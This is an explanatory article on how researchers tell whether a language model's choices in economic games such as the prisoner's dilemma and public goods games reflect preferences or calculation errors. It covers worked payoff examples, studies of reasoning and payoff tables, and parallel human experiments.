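# Doing the calculation for a language model to learn whether its choice in a game was an error or a preference

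## Why a choice in a game does not by itself reveal a preference

In economics, a game is a situation in which each person's outcome depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Economists have long used small games with points or money at stake to study whether people are selfish, fair or trusting. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because companies have begun to let these models shop and negotiate for users. A model may choose an action because it prefers the outcome or because it miscalculated, and researchers can't tell which from the choice alone.

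The best-known of these games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. In the one-shot version they play only once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the version below in *CoopEval*. Each cell lists the model's points first, then the other player's.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
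|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Model defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

When a model cooperates, as OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) did about half the time, there are at least five possible explanations. The model may care about the other player. It may have misread the rules, miscalculated what each action would bring, or calculated correctly but failed to act on the result. Or it may have repeated a familiar answer from its training text.

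### The terms, on one matrix

A payoff is the points or money a player receives for a given combination of the players' choices, such as the 0 points the model gets when it cooperates and the other player defects. The expected value of an action is its average payoff, with each possible payoff weighted by its probability. If the other player cooperates with probability q, the expected value is 2q for cooperating and 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q for defecting. If q is 0.5, cooperating has an expected value of 1 point and defecting has an expected value of 2 points.

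A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do or what the player expects them to do. In this game, defecting is the best response both to cooperation (3 points instead of 2) and to defection (1 instead of 0), so it is a dominant strategy, meaning a best response whatever the others do. Defecting earns exactly one point more at every value of q, so a player who counts only their own points doesn't need to guess what the other will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who switched alone would drop from 1 point to 0, but both players would get 2 points if both cooperated.

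That reasoning assumes a player who cares only about their own points. A social preference is a concern for other players' payoffs, for equality or for the total, as well as for one's own payoff, and it can change which action is best. By cooperating in this matrix, the model loses one point and gives the other player two, whatever the other player does. A model that values the other player's points more than half as much as its own therefore does better to cooperate in either case. A model that dislikes inequality, and minds each point of difference more than losing a third of a point, prefers 2, 2 to 3, 0 but also prefers 1, 1 to 0, 3, so it wants to match the other player's action. Cooperation is therefore a mistake only relative to some aim, and the experimenter does not know the model's aim.

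### Explanations that fit the same choice

A model that gives enough weight to the other player's points makes no error by cooperating, but a model can also cooperate without error and without concern for anyone else. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their decision-making was to the other player's, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six never cooperated at 0 and always cooperated once the score reached some point between 60 and 80 per cent. Their written reasoning focused on their own points and mostly left out the total for both players. Suppose the score is the probability p that the other player makes the same choice, and that the other player otherwise defects. In the matrix above, cooperating then yields an expected 2p points and defecting yields 1, so even a selfish player does better by cooperating once p exceeds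 one half. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice does not cause the other's, but it is not altruistic either way.

Misreading the rules is the easiest of the five explanations to check, because an experimenter can ask the model about the rules. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of a game in which a group must pay enough into a common fund to avert a possible disaster, five models answered all 3,600 questions about the rules correctly. The questions asked for numbers given in the prompt, so the perfect score shows only that the models could find those numbers, not that they could use them. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports that most models passed a comprehension test from a human experiment more than 97 per cent of the time, though success varied by model. For recent models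 and simple games, misreading seems the least likely explanation.

A player miscalculates when it reads the rules correctly but gets the wrong figure for what an action will bring. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma leaves little room for this, since the whole calculation is two comparisons between small numbers. The room for error grows quickly as players, chance events or rounds are added, and in such games a wrong guess about the other players also causes errors. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that cooperation may reflect concern for the other player, a bid for favours in return, or a mistaken view of the opponent. They add that apparent selfishness may come from planning too few steps ahead.

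An execution failure occurs when a model calculates correctly but chooses an action other than the one that best serves its stated aim according to its own figures. Tewolde and colleagues found that in some games GPT-4o wrote that one action was dominant, then submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable". *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls the same failure a "knowing-doing gap". In its test, Google's Gemma 2 27B chose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. The model's reasoning identified the right option 89 per cent of the time, but it often chose another. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) use the term "belief-action gap" for a related failure, in which a model holds usable information about its opponent but does not use it to choose the rewarding action.

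Finally, the model may be repeating a familiar answer. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, and a model can reproduce what people usually write about it without comparing any payoffs. The answer it repeats can be defection. One model in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) cooperated 2 per cent of the time when the prompt named the game and 100 per cent when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. Its defection looked like the result of a correct calculation but depended on recognising the game. Tewolde and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out the game's name and labelling the actions A0 and A1.

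Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested for recitation by changing the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma so that cooperating became the dominant strategy. Qwen3-32B then cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of the final ones. People often defect at the end of the standard game, when nobody can retaliate, but here defecting could only lower the model's score. In the standard game, swapping the order in which the prompt listed the two actions lowered another model's cooperation by 58 percentage points, which no preference over outcomes explains. Bin Tareaf's twelve models were all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the size of these effects may not carry over to the leading systems. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*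 (2026) finds that cooperation in five models also shifts when the experimenter multiplies all payoffs by the same number. That change does not alter the result of any comparison in the previous section, including the one for a player who gives the other's points a fixed weight.

Several of these causes can affect a single choice. Abels and colleagues account for this statistically by fitting a model's apparent concern for its own payoff, others' payoffs, equality and the environment together with its tendencies to plan only a short way ahead, repeat itself or choose at random. The preferences they measured with standard questionnaires and allocation tasks did not consistently predict what the same models did in three social dilemmas. Experiments can address the same problem by giving the model computational help, meaning anything that does a calculation its choice requires. Roughly, if the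 choice changes when the model no longer has to do the calculation, error becomes a more likely explanation.

### Answering at once, reasoning first, calling a tool

How much calculation a model can do depends on how the experimenter lets it answer. A language model writes its output in units of about a short word and does a limited amount of computation for each one. Sobotka and colleagues instruct their models to reply with only a single letter, so any weighing of payoffs must happen in the computation for that letter.

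When a model reasons before answering, it first writes out intermediate steps. Each new piece of text depends on everything before it, so the model can build on a subtotal it has already written. Users can prompt a model to do this ("think step by step"), and developers also train reasoning models to do it unprompted. A model can also hand the calculation to software by calling a tool. It writes a request in a set format, such as an arithmetic expression or a short program, then ordinary software runs it and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there. The arithmetic is then as reliable as the software, provided the model requested the right calculation.

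Changing only how a model answers can reverse its choice. When Bin Tareaf asked Qwen3-8B to reason step by step in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, its cooperation fell by 99 percentage points. The earlier cooperation may have been a hasty error, or writing at length may have led the model to recall the textbook answer to the game. We can't tell which from the drop alone. Newer models seem not to need written working for the one-shot game. In *CoopEval*, Google's Gemini 3 Flash defected both when it reasoned first and when the prompt forbade any explanation.

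### How far models differ in 2026

Early models mostly cooperated. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes an experiment with 100-round games in which Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person. The newer models in *CoopEval*, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, almost always defected across four one-shot dilemmas. Kundu and colleagues tested a largely different set of nine models in the plain prisoner's dilemma, and all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

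These findings are weaker evidence about preferences than they seem, because the *CoopEval* prompt tells each model to maximise its own points. A model that defects under that instruction has understood its task and carried it out, but this does not show what it would do if it were given no goal. GPT-4o's cooperation is more surprising. The instruction leaves little room for concern for the other player, so it is natural to suspect some kind of error.

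*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) found that cooperation varied widely among 25 models from seven developers. The study's sample prompt gives the rules, the history of play and a request for a choice, but no goal. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in one-shot experiments. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent over successive versions. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so the decline at OpenAI does not hold for every size of model.

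Most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and over ten rounds cooperation can benefit a selfish player whose partner returns it. The final round is the closest thing to a one-shot game in these data. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated in more than half of the earlier rounds, never did. Affonso reads the Claude result as cooperation valued for its own sake, but concedes that the model may simply not be inclined to use backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first. In the last round, backward induction only requires comparing payoffs of 3 with 2 and 1 with 0 (or their equivalents). A model that cooperates there may have made the comparison and set it aside, or may never have made it.

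Other 2026 experiments also leave it unclear whether a model's choice reflects a preference. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), where groups of identical models contributed tokens to a common pot, cooperation ranged from 100 per cent for Claude to 0 for Qwen. Claude contributed an average of 10.0 tokens out of 20, and it could have chosen exactly half because it considered that fair or just because 10 is a convenient round number. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people's cooperation fell from 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner to 28.5 per cent with changing partners. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, which could reflect firm altruism or a failure to work out that a partner it won't meet again cannot return the favour.

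Whether the choice was an error or a preference affects how to change it. If the model made an arithmetical error, giving it a calculator may fix the problem, and a more capable successor may not make the same error. A preference would remain in both cases, so someone who wanted the model to negotiate differently would have to change its instructions or its training.

### Four forms of computational help

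To choose in a game, a player has to turn the rules into payoffs, estimate what the others will do, average the payoffs into expected values, compare the actions against some aim, and produce the chosen action. Experimenters can take over part of this work in four main ways.

| Form of help | What it could look like in the matrix above | Step it takes over | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
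| Stated values | "If the other player is equally likely to do either, cooperating brings you 1 point on average and defecting 2" | Averaging, and often the estimate of the others | Compare the actions, with or without weight on the other player |
| Stated best responses | "Defecting brings you more points whatever the other player does" | Averaging and the comparison of own payoffs | Decide whether own payoff should settle the matter |
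| Outcome tables | The matrix itself | Turning rules into payoffs | Estimate, average and compare |
| Tools | A calculator, a code interpreter, a random number generator | The arithmetic or random draw that the model requests | Decide what to request, and use the result |

The forms differ in how much they leave the model to decide. An outcome table lists every player's payoffs, so a model can use it even if its preference is for equality or a high total. Stated values usually cover only the model's own payoff. A stated best response is close to advice, and a model may follow it as an instruction rather than use it as information. Random number tools are used in games that call for a mixed strategy, which picks among actions at random with set probabilities, because language models are poor at choosing randomly on their own.

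Ordinary experiments often do some of the calculation for the model already. The *CoopEval* prompt describes all four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma in words, which amounts to an outcome table. Tewolde and colleagues also let each model give percentages for its actions and made the random draw for it, so little calculation is left to take over in so small a game. Their three-player public goods game, in which each player either contributes one point to a common pool or keeps it, gives formulas instead. If k players contribute, each contributor receives 1.5 × k / 3 points and anyone who holds back receives 1 + 1.5 × k / 3. Contributing costs a player half a point, because it also raises k by one. A model has to notice this change in k before it can weigh the cost against the benefit to the others, since comparing the formulas at the same k makes the cost look like a full point.

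## A worked example of the test in a public goods game

Suppose four players in a public goods game have 20 dollars each and can put any part of that into a common pool. Every dollar in the pool pays 0.50 to each of the four, including the player who contributed it. Contributing a dollar therefore loses the contributor 0.50 and gives the other three players 1.50 in total. If all four contribute everything, they finish with 40 dollars each, and if nobody contributes, they finish with 20. Contributing nothing is still the dominant strategy for a player who counts only their own money, because each contributed dollar loses them 0.50 whatever the others do.

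Here is part of the outcome table, for the case in which each of the other three contributes 10 dollars.

| Model contributes | Model ends with | Each other player ends with | Other three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 25 | 75 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 20 | 25 | 35 | 105 |

Let a be the weight a player puts on a dollar for the others, compared with a dollar of their own. A contributed dollar is then worth −0.50 + 1.50a to that player, which is positive only if a exceeds 1/3. The player does best to contribute all 20 dollars if a is above that threshold and nothing if it is below. Contributing exactly half requires another motive, such as a dislike of inequality. In the table, each dollar the model contributes up to 10 narrows the gap between it and each of the others by one dollar, at a cost of 0.50. A player willing to pay more than 0.50 to narrow the gaps by a dollar therefore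 contributes exactly 10.

### What three contributors do when they see the outcomes

A player acts on estimates, which may be wrong. Let r be the amount the player thinks it gets back from a contributed dollar (in truth 0.50), and R the amount it thinks the others get in total (in truth 1.50). The value it sees in contributing a dollar is

v = r − 1 + aR

Players also choose inconsistently. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, combined altruism and decision error in one model of how much people contribute. Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, fitted a model of this kind to choices by students. In it, every option has some chance of being chosen, and the chance rises with the option's value, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. If the only options are to contribute 20 dollars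 or nothing, the probability of contributing is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(20βv + h))

β measures how reliably the player picks the option it values more. At β = 0 the values have no influence on the choice, and at a very high β the player almost never picks the option it values less. The term h represents habit, a pull towards contributing that doesn't depend on the payoffs.

Three contributors all have β = 0.3. The first cares only about its own money but mistakes the 2.00 that each dollar pays to the whole group for its own return, so it expects a profit of 1.00 on every dollar (r = 2, a = 0, v = 1). The second has the right figures and gives the others' money half the weight of its own (a = 0.5, v = 0.25). The third also has the right figures and no concern for the others (v = −0.5), but its strong habit of contributing (h = 6) outweighs the loss. The table gives the probability that each one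 contributes.

| | Thought giving pays | Cares about others | Gives by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 99.8% | 82% | 95% |
| Shown the true outcomes | 5% | 82% | 95% |
| Shown the true outcomes, with others' return cut to 0.10 each | 5% | 11% | 95% |

Without help, all three usually contribute. Once they are given the true outcomes, the first contributor's estimate of its own return falls from 2.00 to 0.50, and it stops contributing. The other two keep contributing because the outcomes gave them no new information.

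The last row shows how an experimenter could separate concern for others from habit. If a contributed dollar still returns 0.50 to the giver but pays only 0.10 to each of the others, the second contributor's v falls to −0.35 and it mostly stops contributing, while the third does not react. Goeree and colleagues varied the two returns separately, asking 32 students to divide 25 tokens in ten versions of the game. In groups of four with the cost of giving held fixed, the average contribution rose from 4.9 to 10.5 tokens when the return to each other person rose from 2 to 6 cents. Neither habit alone nor random error by people who care only about their own earnings would produce that increase. The students also gave more when giving cost them less. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1996), in *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments*, likewise attributed excess giving to a mixture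 of random variation and a few altruists.

The noise also means that an experimenter has to run each version, with and without help, many times and compare how often each answer appears. With only one run of each, the second contributor would give two different answers about 30 per cent of the time even if the help had no effect.

### Reading a changed or an unchanged choice

A changed choice is evidence of error only if the help added correct information, the model understood it, and it did not change the model's aim. In the formula, the help should correct r and R and leave a, β and h unchanged. Any of these conditions can fail, and the choice can still change just as it would if an error had been corrected.

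First, the information must be correct. Suppose the help lists the giver's cost per contributed dollar as a full dollar, leaving out the 0.50 that comes back. The second contributor then values giving a dollar at −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 and stops. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that its earlier giving was a mistake, when it stopped only because of the error in the help.

The help may also change the model's goal. "You lose 0.50 on every dollar you contribute" is true, but a model may take it as a hint to avoid losses. If the hint lowers the second contributor's a from 0.5 to 0.2, then v becomes −0.2 and the model stops contributing, as the first contributor did. Experimenters can check for this with placebo help, which is added text of similar length with no relevant information, although a placebo does not reproduce every hint that a true figure can give.

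Finally, a model can misread the payoff table. A selfish model that mistook the other players' column for its own would conclude that its payoff rises with every dollar it contributes, and would start to contribute. This failure is the easiest to detect, because the experimenter can ask the model what its own payoff would be at each contribution.

Even when all three premises hold, a changed choice does not show that the model is selfish. A player with a = 0.25 who thinks that a contributed dollar pays 1.00 to each of the others would value contributing at −0.50 + 0.75 = 0.25, and so would contribute. The true figures correct its overestimate of how much a contribution helps the others. The value falls to −0.125 and the player stops contributing, though it cares about the others as much as before.

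An unchanged choice is harder to interpret. The model may have preferred the result all along, or it may have made an error too small to affect the choice. It may not have read the help, which questions about the figures can reveal. It may also have worked out that contributing doesn't serve its aim, then contributed anyway. Asking the model for its aim and the action that best serves it can reveal this execution failure. Finally, the model may be acting from habit. Changing the others' return, as in the last row of the table, tests for this.

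To see how strong the evidence is, suppose an experimenter considers the three contributors equally likely and is sure that the premises hold. If a model contributes without help but not with it, the probability that it had thought giving pays rises from 33 to 83 per cent. If it contributes both times, that probability falls to 3 per cent, leaving 41 per cent for concern for others and 56 per cent for habit. A changed choice is therefore fairly clear evidence of error, while an unchanged one mostly rules out one kind of error and is weak evidence of preference.

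The help should also show everyone's payoffs. If it states only that the model will end with 35, 30 or 25 dollars, it corrects r but not R. The player with a = 0.25 in the example above would keep contributing, because its error was about the others' returns, and the experimenter would wrongly count its giving as an informed preference. Stating only the model's payoff may also suggest that this payoff is the one that matters. The full table corrects both estimates, though a column of other people's earnings may bias the model toward generosity.

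### Models that reason first give less

Letting a model reason before it answers is a less direct way to help it calculate. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tried this in nearly the same game. Each of four players had 100 points and could either keep them all or contribute them all. The experimenters doubled the contributions and split them equally, so each contributed point returned 0.5 points to every player. The prompt gave the model no goal, and they ran each condition 100 times.

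GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered at once. Five or six written reasoning steps cut that by about 60 per cent, and with 15 steps it contributed 33 per cent of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again had a similar effect. Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers.

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
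|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93% |

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens per round, and each copy could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. The prompts again set no goal. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average and o1-preview 9.2, against 13.7 for GPT-4o and 18.7 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. However, more reasoning did not always reduce contributions. o3-mini, a reasoning model with adjustable effort, contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high.

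The data don't establish that these models gave by mistake and that reasoning corrected them, and the formula shows why. Written reasoning can correct r and R, but it can also lower a, raise β or break a habit, and any of these can reduce giving. In one of Li and Shirado's examples, GPT-4o's five steps began with clarifying the objective and ended with "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The prompt didn't ask for self-interest, so the model appears to have introduced that aim while reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also associate failures to cooperate with self-interested optimisation in the models' stated reasons.

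A corrected miscalculation is even less likely to explain Li and Shirado's results in the dictator game, where one player divides 100 points with a partner who has no say. There is almost nothing to miscalculate, since every point given is a point lost. Giving still fell in all four pairs, for example from 47 to 30 points for the Gemini models and from 49 to 28 for the DeepSeek models. Most of the pairs compare two separately trained models, so the difference may also come from training. The exception is Claude, where only the thinking mode changed, and its giving fell from 41 to 32 points.

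Research on people ran into the same problem. People who decide quickly in public goods games tend to give more, and some researchers concluded that generosity is intuitive. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2016), in *Error Prone Inference from Response Time*, pointed out that a selfish player does best in the standard game by giving nothing, so every mistake such a player makes looks generous. They changed the payoffs so that a selfish player did best by giving a positive amount, below the midpoint of the range in one version and above it in another. Quick deciders gave more than slow ones in the first version and less in the second. The quick deciders' average contributions hardly differed between the two versions, and they chose amounts that lowered both their own and the group's earnings more often than slow deciders did. In further versions, where giving everything made everyone worse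 off, quick deciders still gave everything more often than slow ones.

The same change would work for language models, and Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma with cooperation as the dominant strategy follows similar logic. In the worked example, an experimenter could add a bonus of 0.60 for each dollar contributed. The giver would then get back 1.10 per dollar, and contributing less than 20 dollars would cost both the giver and the others money. If a model kept money back without reasoning but contributed all of it after reasoning, it would have been making errors that reasoning removed. This version would not reveal whether a model gave everything out of habit, so versions in which giving everything lowers the giver's payoff are also useful.

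### Estimating preferences and errors together

Abels and colleagues built their statistical method, the Preference-Behavior Model, to separate preference from error without giving any help, by fitting how choices respond to many different payoffs. It describes what a player wants with a utility function:

U = m[(1 − s)X + sY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's, and E is an environmental outcome that nobody receives as money. The weights m, q and e set the importance of money, equality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to one, and q is negative for a player who likes inequality. The share s divides the weight on money between the two players. The a in the worked example equals s/(1 − s), so the threshold of 1/3 corresponds to s = 1/4.

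Five further parameters describe how choices depart from the option with the highest utility. Precision is the β of the worked example. A discount factor reduces the importance of later rounds, and a planning parameter, ω, is the probability that the player looks only one round ahead. A repetition term makes the player more or less likely to repeat its last move. The lapse rate, ε, is the probability that it picks at random among the 11 available actions. The probability of an action is

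P = (1 − ε)[(1 − ω)P(full) + ωP(one)] + ε/11

where P(full) and P(one) are its probabilities under full planning and one-round planning. The repetition term captures habit within a game, but not a familiar answer carried over from training text, since it has no effect on the first move.

Fitting the model means finding the values of these parameters that make the observed choices most probable, and estimating how uncertain those values are. A low contribution might reflect little concern for the partner, planning only a few rounds ahead, or heavy discounting. Using varied games helps to distinguish these explanations, since planning cannot matter in a one-round game, for example.

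Abels and colleagues collected choices from three open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, in three games. Each model played with a scripted partner, and the prompt included the partner's rule. Games lasted one to five rounds, with 10 tokens per round. The first was a two-player public goods game. In the second, a collective-risk dilemma, the players risked losing part of what they kept if their joint contributions fell short of a threshold. In the third, they drew on a shared resource that regrew but could collapse. Each game had 500 scenarios that varied in returns, length and partner.

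The models looked much more selfish in the games than in standard tests of preference. In 15 such tests, which mostly involve choosing among set allocations, all three models weighted their own and the other person's money about equally (s near 0.5), but s was close to zero in every game. The gap persisted in final rounds, where there are no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning across rounds cannot fully explain it.

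The fitted model also passed several checks. The average estimate of s in the games was 0.05 when the language models were prompted to care only about their own money and 0.93 when they were prompted to care only about the other player's. Fitting preferences and errors together predicted new choices better than fitting preferences alone and assuming nearly perfect choice. With a few exceptions, a model fitted to one game predicted choices in another at least as accurately as a perfect planner with the instructed preferences. These checks show that the estimates capture something consistent, but not that it is preference rather than error. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not uniquely separate the two.

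The Preference-Behavior Model calculates the value of each action from the true rules of the game, so it has no parameter for a player who consistently gets the payoffs wrong. Suppose each dollar contributed truly returns r to the contributor and R to the rest of the group. The contributor who mistook the group's return for its own valued contributing a dollar at r + R − 1. An altruist who counts everyone's money equally (a = 1) gives it the same value. The two behave identically at every possible return, so varying the payoffs can't tell them apart. Showing them the outcome table can, because only the mistaken player would stop contributing.

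The opposite error may help explain the gap between the tests and the games. In an allocation task, the other person's payoff is usually part of the option, but in the games a model has to work it out from a rule. A model that cared about its partner but skipped this step would look selfish. The fitted values don't show whether this happened. Repeating the games with everyone's payoffs displayed would test this directly, and a rise in s would suggest that the models had overlooked their effect on the partner.

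### Whether there is a stable preference to find

The test assumes that a model has an aim that stays the same when the calculation is done for it. Some researchers doubt this, because small changes in wording can change a model's choices as much as a change in payoffs does. If the model's aim is only whatever the latest prompt evokes, there is no answer to whether its choice was an error or a preference.

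Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues provide evidence for this objection in *What Do LLMs Want?* (2026). They gave ten open models a version of the dictator game, and most offered the other player close to half of the pot. When they presented the same decision as a currency trader's choice of what discount to offer a buyer, offers moved towards zero. Offers also depended on the prompt's point of view. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6 per cent of the pot when it advised the dividing player, 29 per cent when the prompt addressed it as that player, and 51 per cent when the prompt described the game in the third person and asked it to take that player's role.

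Some of these shifts are compatible with a stable preference. A person might share a windfall with a stranger and still refuse to give a discount to a financial institution. An adviser who recommends keeping everything may be serving the client. Cook and colleagues also found signs in the models' written reasoning that the trading version changed their offers partly by steering them away from the academic literature on such games. If so, the models were partly repeating that literature when they made their original offers. That makes it harder to read the offers as preferences, but it doesn't show that the models have none. The difference between 29 and 51 per cent is harder to reconcile with a stable preference, because the model was playing for itself in both versions.

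Cook and colleagues nevertheless describe the preferences in the dictator game as consistent. The share offered did not vary with the size of the pot, a utility function that includes a dislike of inequality fitted the offers with little noise, and changes of framing shifted the offers in predictable directions. The first two findings are weak evidence of consistent preferences. A model that had memorised "offer half" would also offer the same share of any pot, and Cook and colleagues concede that their utility function is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour in this game.

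Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence from inside a model in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B in a dictator game when a prompt told it to be generous and when a prompt told it to be selfish. They then added or subtracted the difference while the model made other decisions. Adding it raised contributions in a public goods game, and in a trust game it raised the average investment from 16 to 43 per cent of the model's money. Subtracting it lowered that investment to 3 per cent. Neither change had much effect on the model's answers to three numerical puzzles that involved no other person. At least in this small model, the same internal features influence giving across several games, so its giving is more than a collection of unrelated reactions to wording. These results don't show that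 the model's level of generosity stays the same from one prompt to the next.

The test just needs the model's aim to stay the same between two versions of one prompt, one that includes the calculation and one that doesn't. The result applies only to that framing, because a model may give by mistake in a game about a common pool and by preference in a game about a gift. Running both versions under several framings shows how far the finding extends. If rewording the prompt without adding information changes the choice as much as including the calculation does, the experimenter can't attribute the change to the information.

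## What payoff tables and calculators did in human experiments

Economists have given participants payoff tables since at least the 1960s, usually to spare them arithmetic. Economists later tested whether the tables changed how people played, and found that the same kind of help could make people more cooperative in one game and less generous in another.

### Payoff tables in a market game

In *The Effect of Payoff Tables on Experimental Oligopoly Behavior*, Gürerk and Selten (2010) had 180 students run firms in a Cournot oligopoly, a market in which a few firms each decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Each market had two, three or four firms, and the same students stayed together for 100 periods. In every period each firm chose a quantity from 0 to 60. If total output was X, each unit sold for 60 − X, or for nothing once X passed 60. Production cost nothing,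 so a firm's profit was its quantity times the price. After each period the students saw every firm's quantity and profit.

Firms in half the markets also received a payoff table. It had a row for each quantity the firm could choose, a column for each total its competitors might produce, and the firm's profit in each cell. These are a few of the cells for a market with two firms.

| | Other firm makes 15 | Other firm makes 20 | Other firm makes 22 |
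|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm makes 15** | 450 | 375 | 345 |
| **Firm makes 20** | 500 | 400 | 360 |
| **Firm makes 22** | 506 | 396 | 352 |

The two firms earn the most in total if they produce 30 units between them, for example 15 each for a profit of 450 each. But a firm that expects the other to make 15 can earn 506 by making 22, which leaves the other with 345. In the Nash equilibrium that Gürerk and Selten use as a benchmark, both firms make 20 and earn 400. Economists call it collusion when firms hold output below that level to keep the price up, which harms customers but is cooperation between the firms.

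Gürerk and Selten expected that a payoff table could move play toward either the collusive quantity or the best response, since it makes both easier to find. In the first five periods, 49 per cent of choices with a table were closest to the collusive quantity, against 29 per cent without one. In markets with two firms, the table lowered output by 10 per cent over the first ten periods, but firms without tables later learned to collude too, and the average difference over the experiment was 6 per cent. With three firms, the table made almost no difference in the first ten periods but lowered output by 20 per cent on average. In periods 61 to 90, 11 of the 30 markets with tables were collusive, against 8 of the 30 without.

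The students could read the best response to their competitors' last output from the table, but they chose it in only 8 per cent of the cases where it was possible, compared with 7 per cent without the table. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found something similar in much longer market games, where people eventually learned to cooperate but apparently never learned the best-response function.

Tables could have increased cooperation even if the students cared only about their own profits. Over 100 periods with the same competitors, a selfish player has reason to hold back output if the others do the same, because 450 per period is better than 400. Some students may not have noticed this until they had a table. Correcting a selfish player's mistake in a one-shot public goods game makes that player give less, but here it could make the player cooperate more. An experimenter therefore has to work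 out whether the help should make a selfish player more or less cooperative in the particular game before interpreting the change.

A detailed payoff table can have opposite effects within one type of game, depending on the payoffs. Gürerk and Selten cite a public goods experiment by Saijo and Nakamura (1995), who gave people either a rough table or a detailed one. The detailed table raised contributions when each contributed unit returned a lot to the group's members, and lowered them when it returned little.

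### A calculator that gives the best response

In *A profit table or a profit calculator?*, Requate and Waichman (2010) gave some players in two-firm markets a table of profits and others a calculator that worked out the profit for quantities they entered. The two groups' results were indistinguishable, which suggests that the format matters little when both give the same information and leave players to compare the profits themselves.

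Requate and Waichman also tested a calculator with an option that supplied the best response. With this option, output tended to rise to the Nash equilibrium level and collusion became less common. In the market above, profits would fall from 450 each towards 400 each. The option correctly gave the quantity that earns the most in a single period against a given rival output, but maximizing single-period profit is the wrong goal for a player who wants to earn as much as possible over a repeated game.

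Players who didn't know their best response may have learned it from the option, or players may have taken the option as a hint that they should look for the best response. Either way, an experimenter who used only this form of help would have seen cooperation fall and might have concluded that people had been cooperating by mistake. In Gürerk and Selten's experiment, by contrast, students cooperated more when they could see all of their own possible profits.

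### A table that made workers less generous

Charness, Frechette and Kagel (2001), in *How Robust is Laboratory Gift Exchange?*, found the effect of a payoff table by accident. They had planned to study teams of workers, but their first participants were much less generous than those in most earlier experiments. Their instructions included a payoff table, unlike those of an earlier experiment with more generous participants. This difference seemed potentially important, so they ran the game with and without the table.

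In this gift-exchange game, a manager offers a wage w between 0 and 100, and an employee then chooses an effort level e between 0.1 and 1. The manager earns (100 − w)e. The employee earns the wage minus the cost of effort, which rises from 0 at the lowest level to 18 at the highest. An employee who cares only about their own money always chooses the lowest effort. But many people work harder for a higher wage, and economists have taken this as evidence that people return kindness. The 114 participants played ten periods and changed partners each period.

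All participants received the formulas and the costs of effort, and had to calculate both players' earnings in three exercises before the game began. The only difference was that some participants also had an outcome table on the last page of their instructions, showing what both players would earn at each effort level for wages in steps of 10. The average wage was 39.8 without the table and 33.5 with it, and average effort was 0.315 without it and 0.227 with it. Effort above the minimum was about 41 per cent lower with the table.

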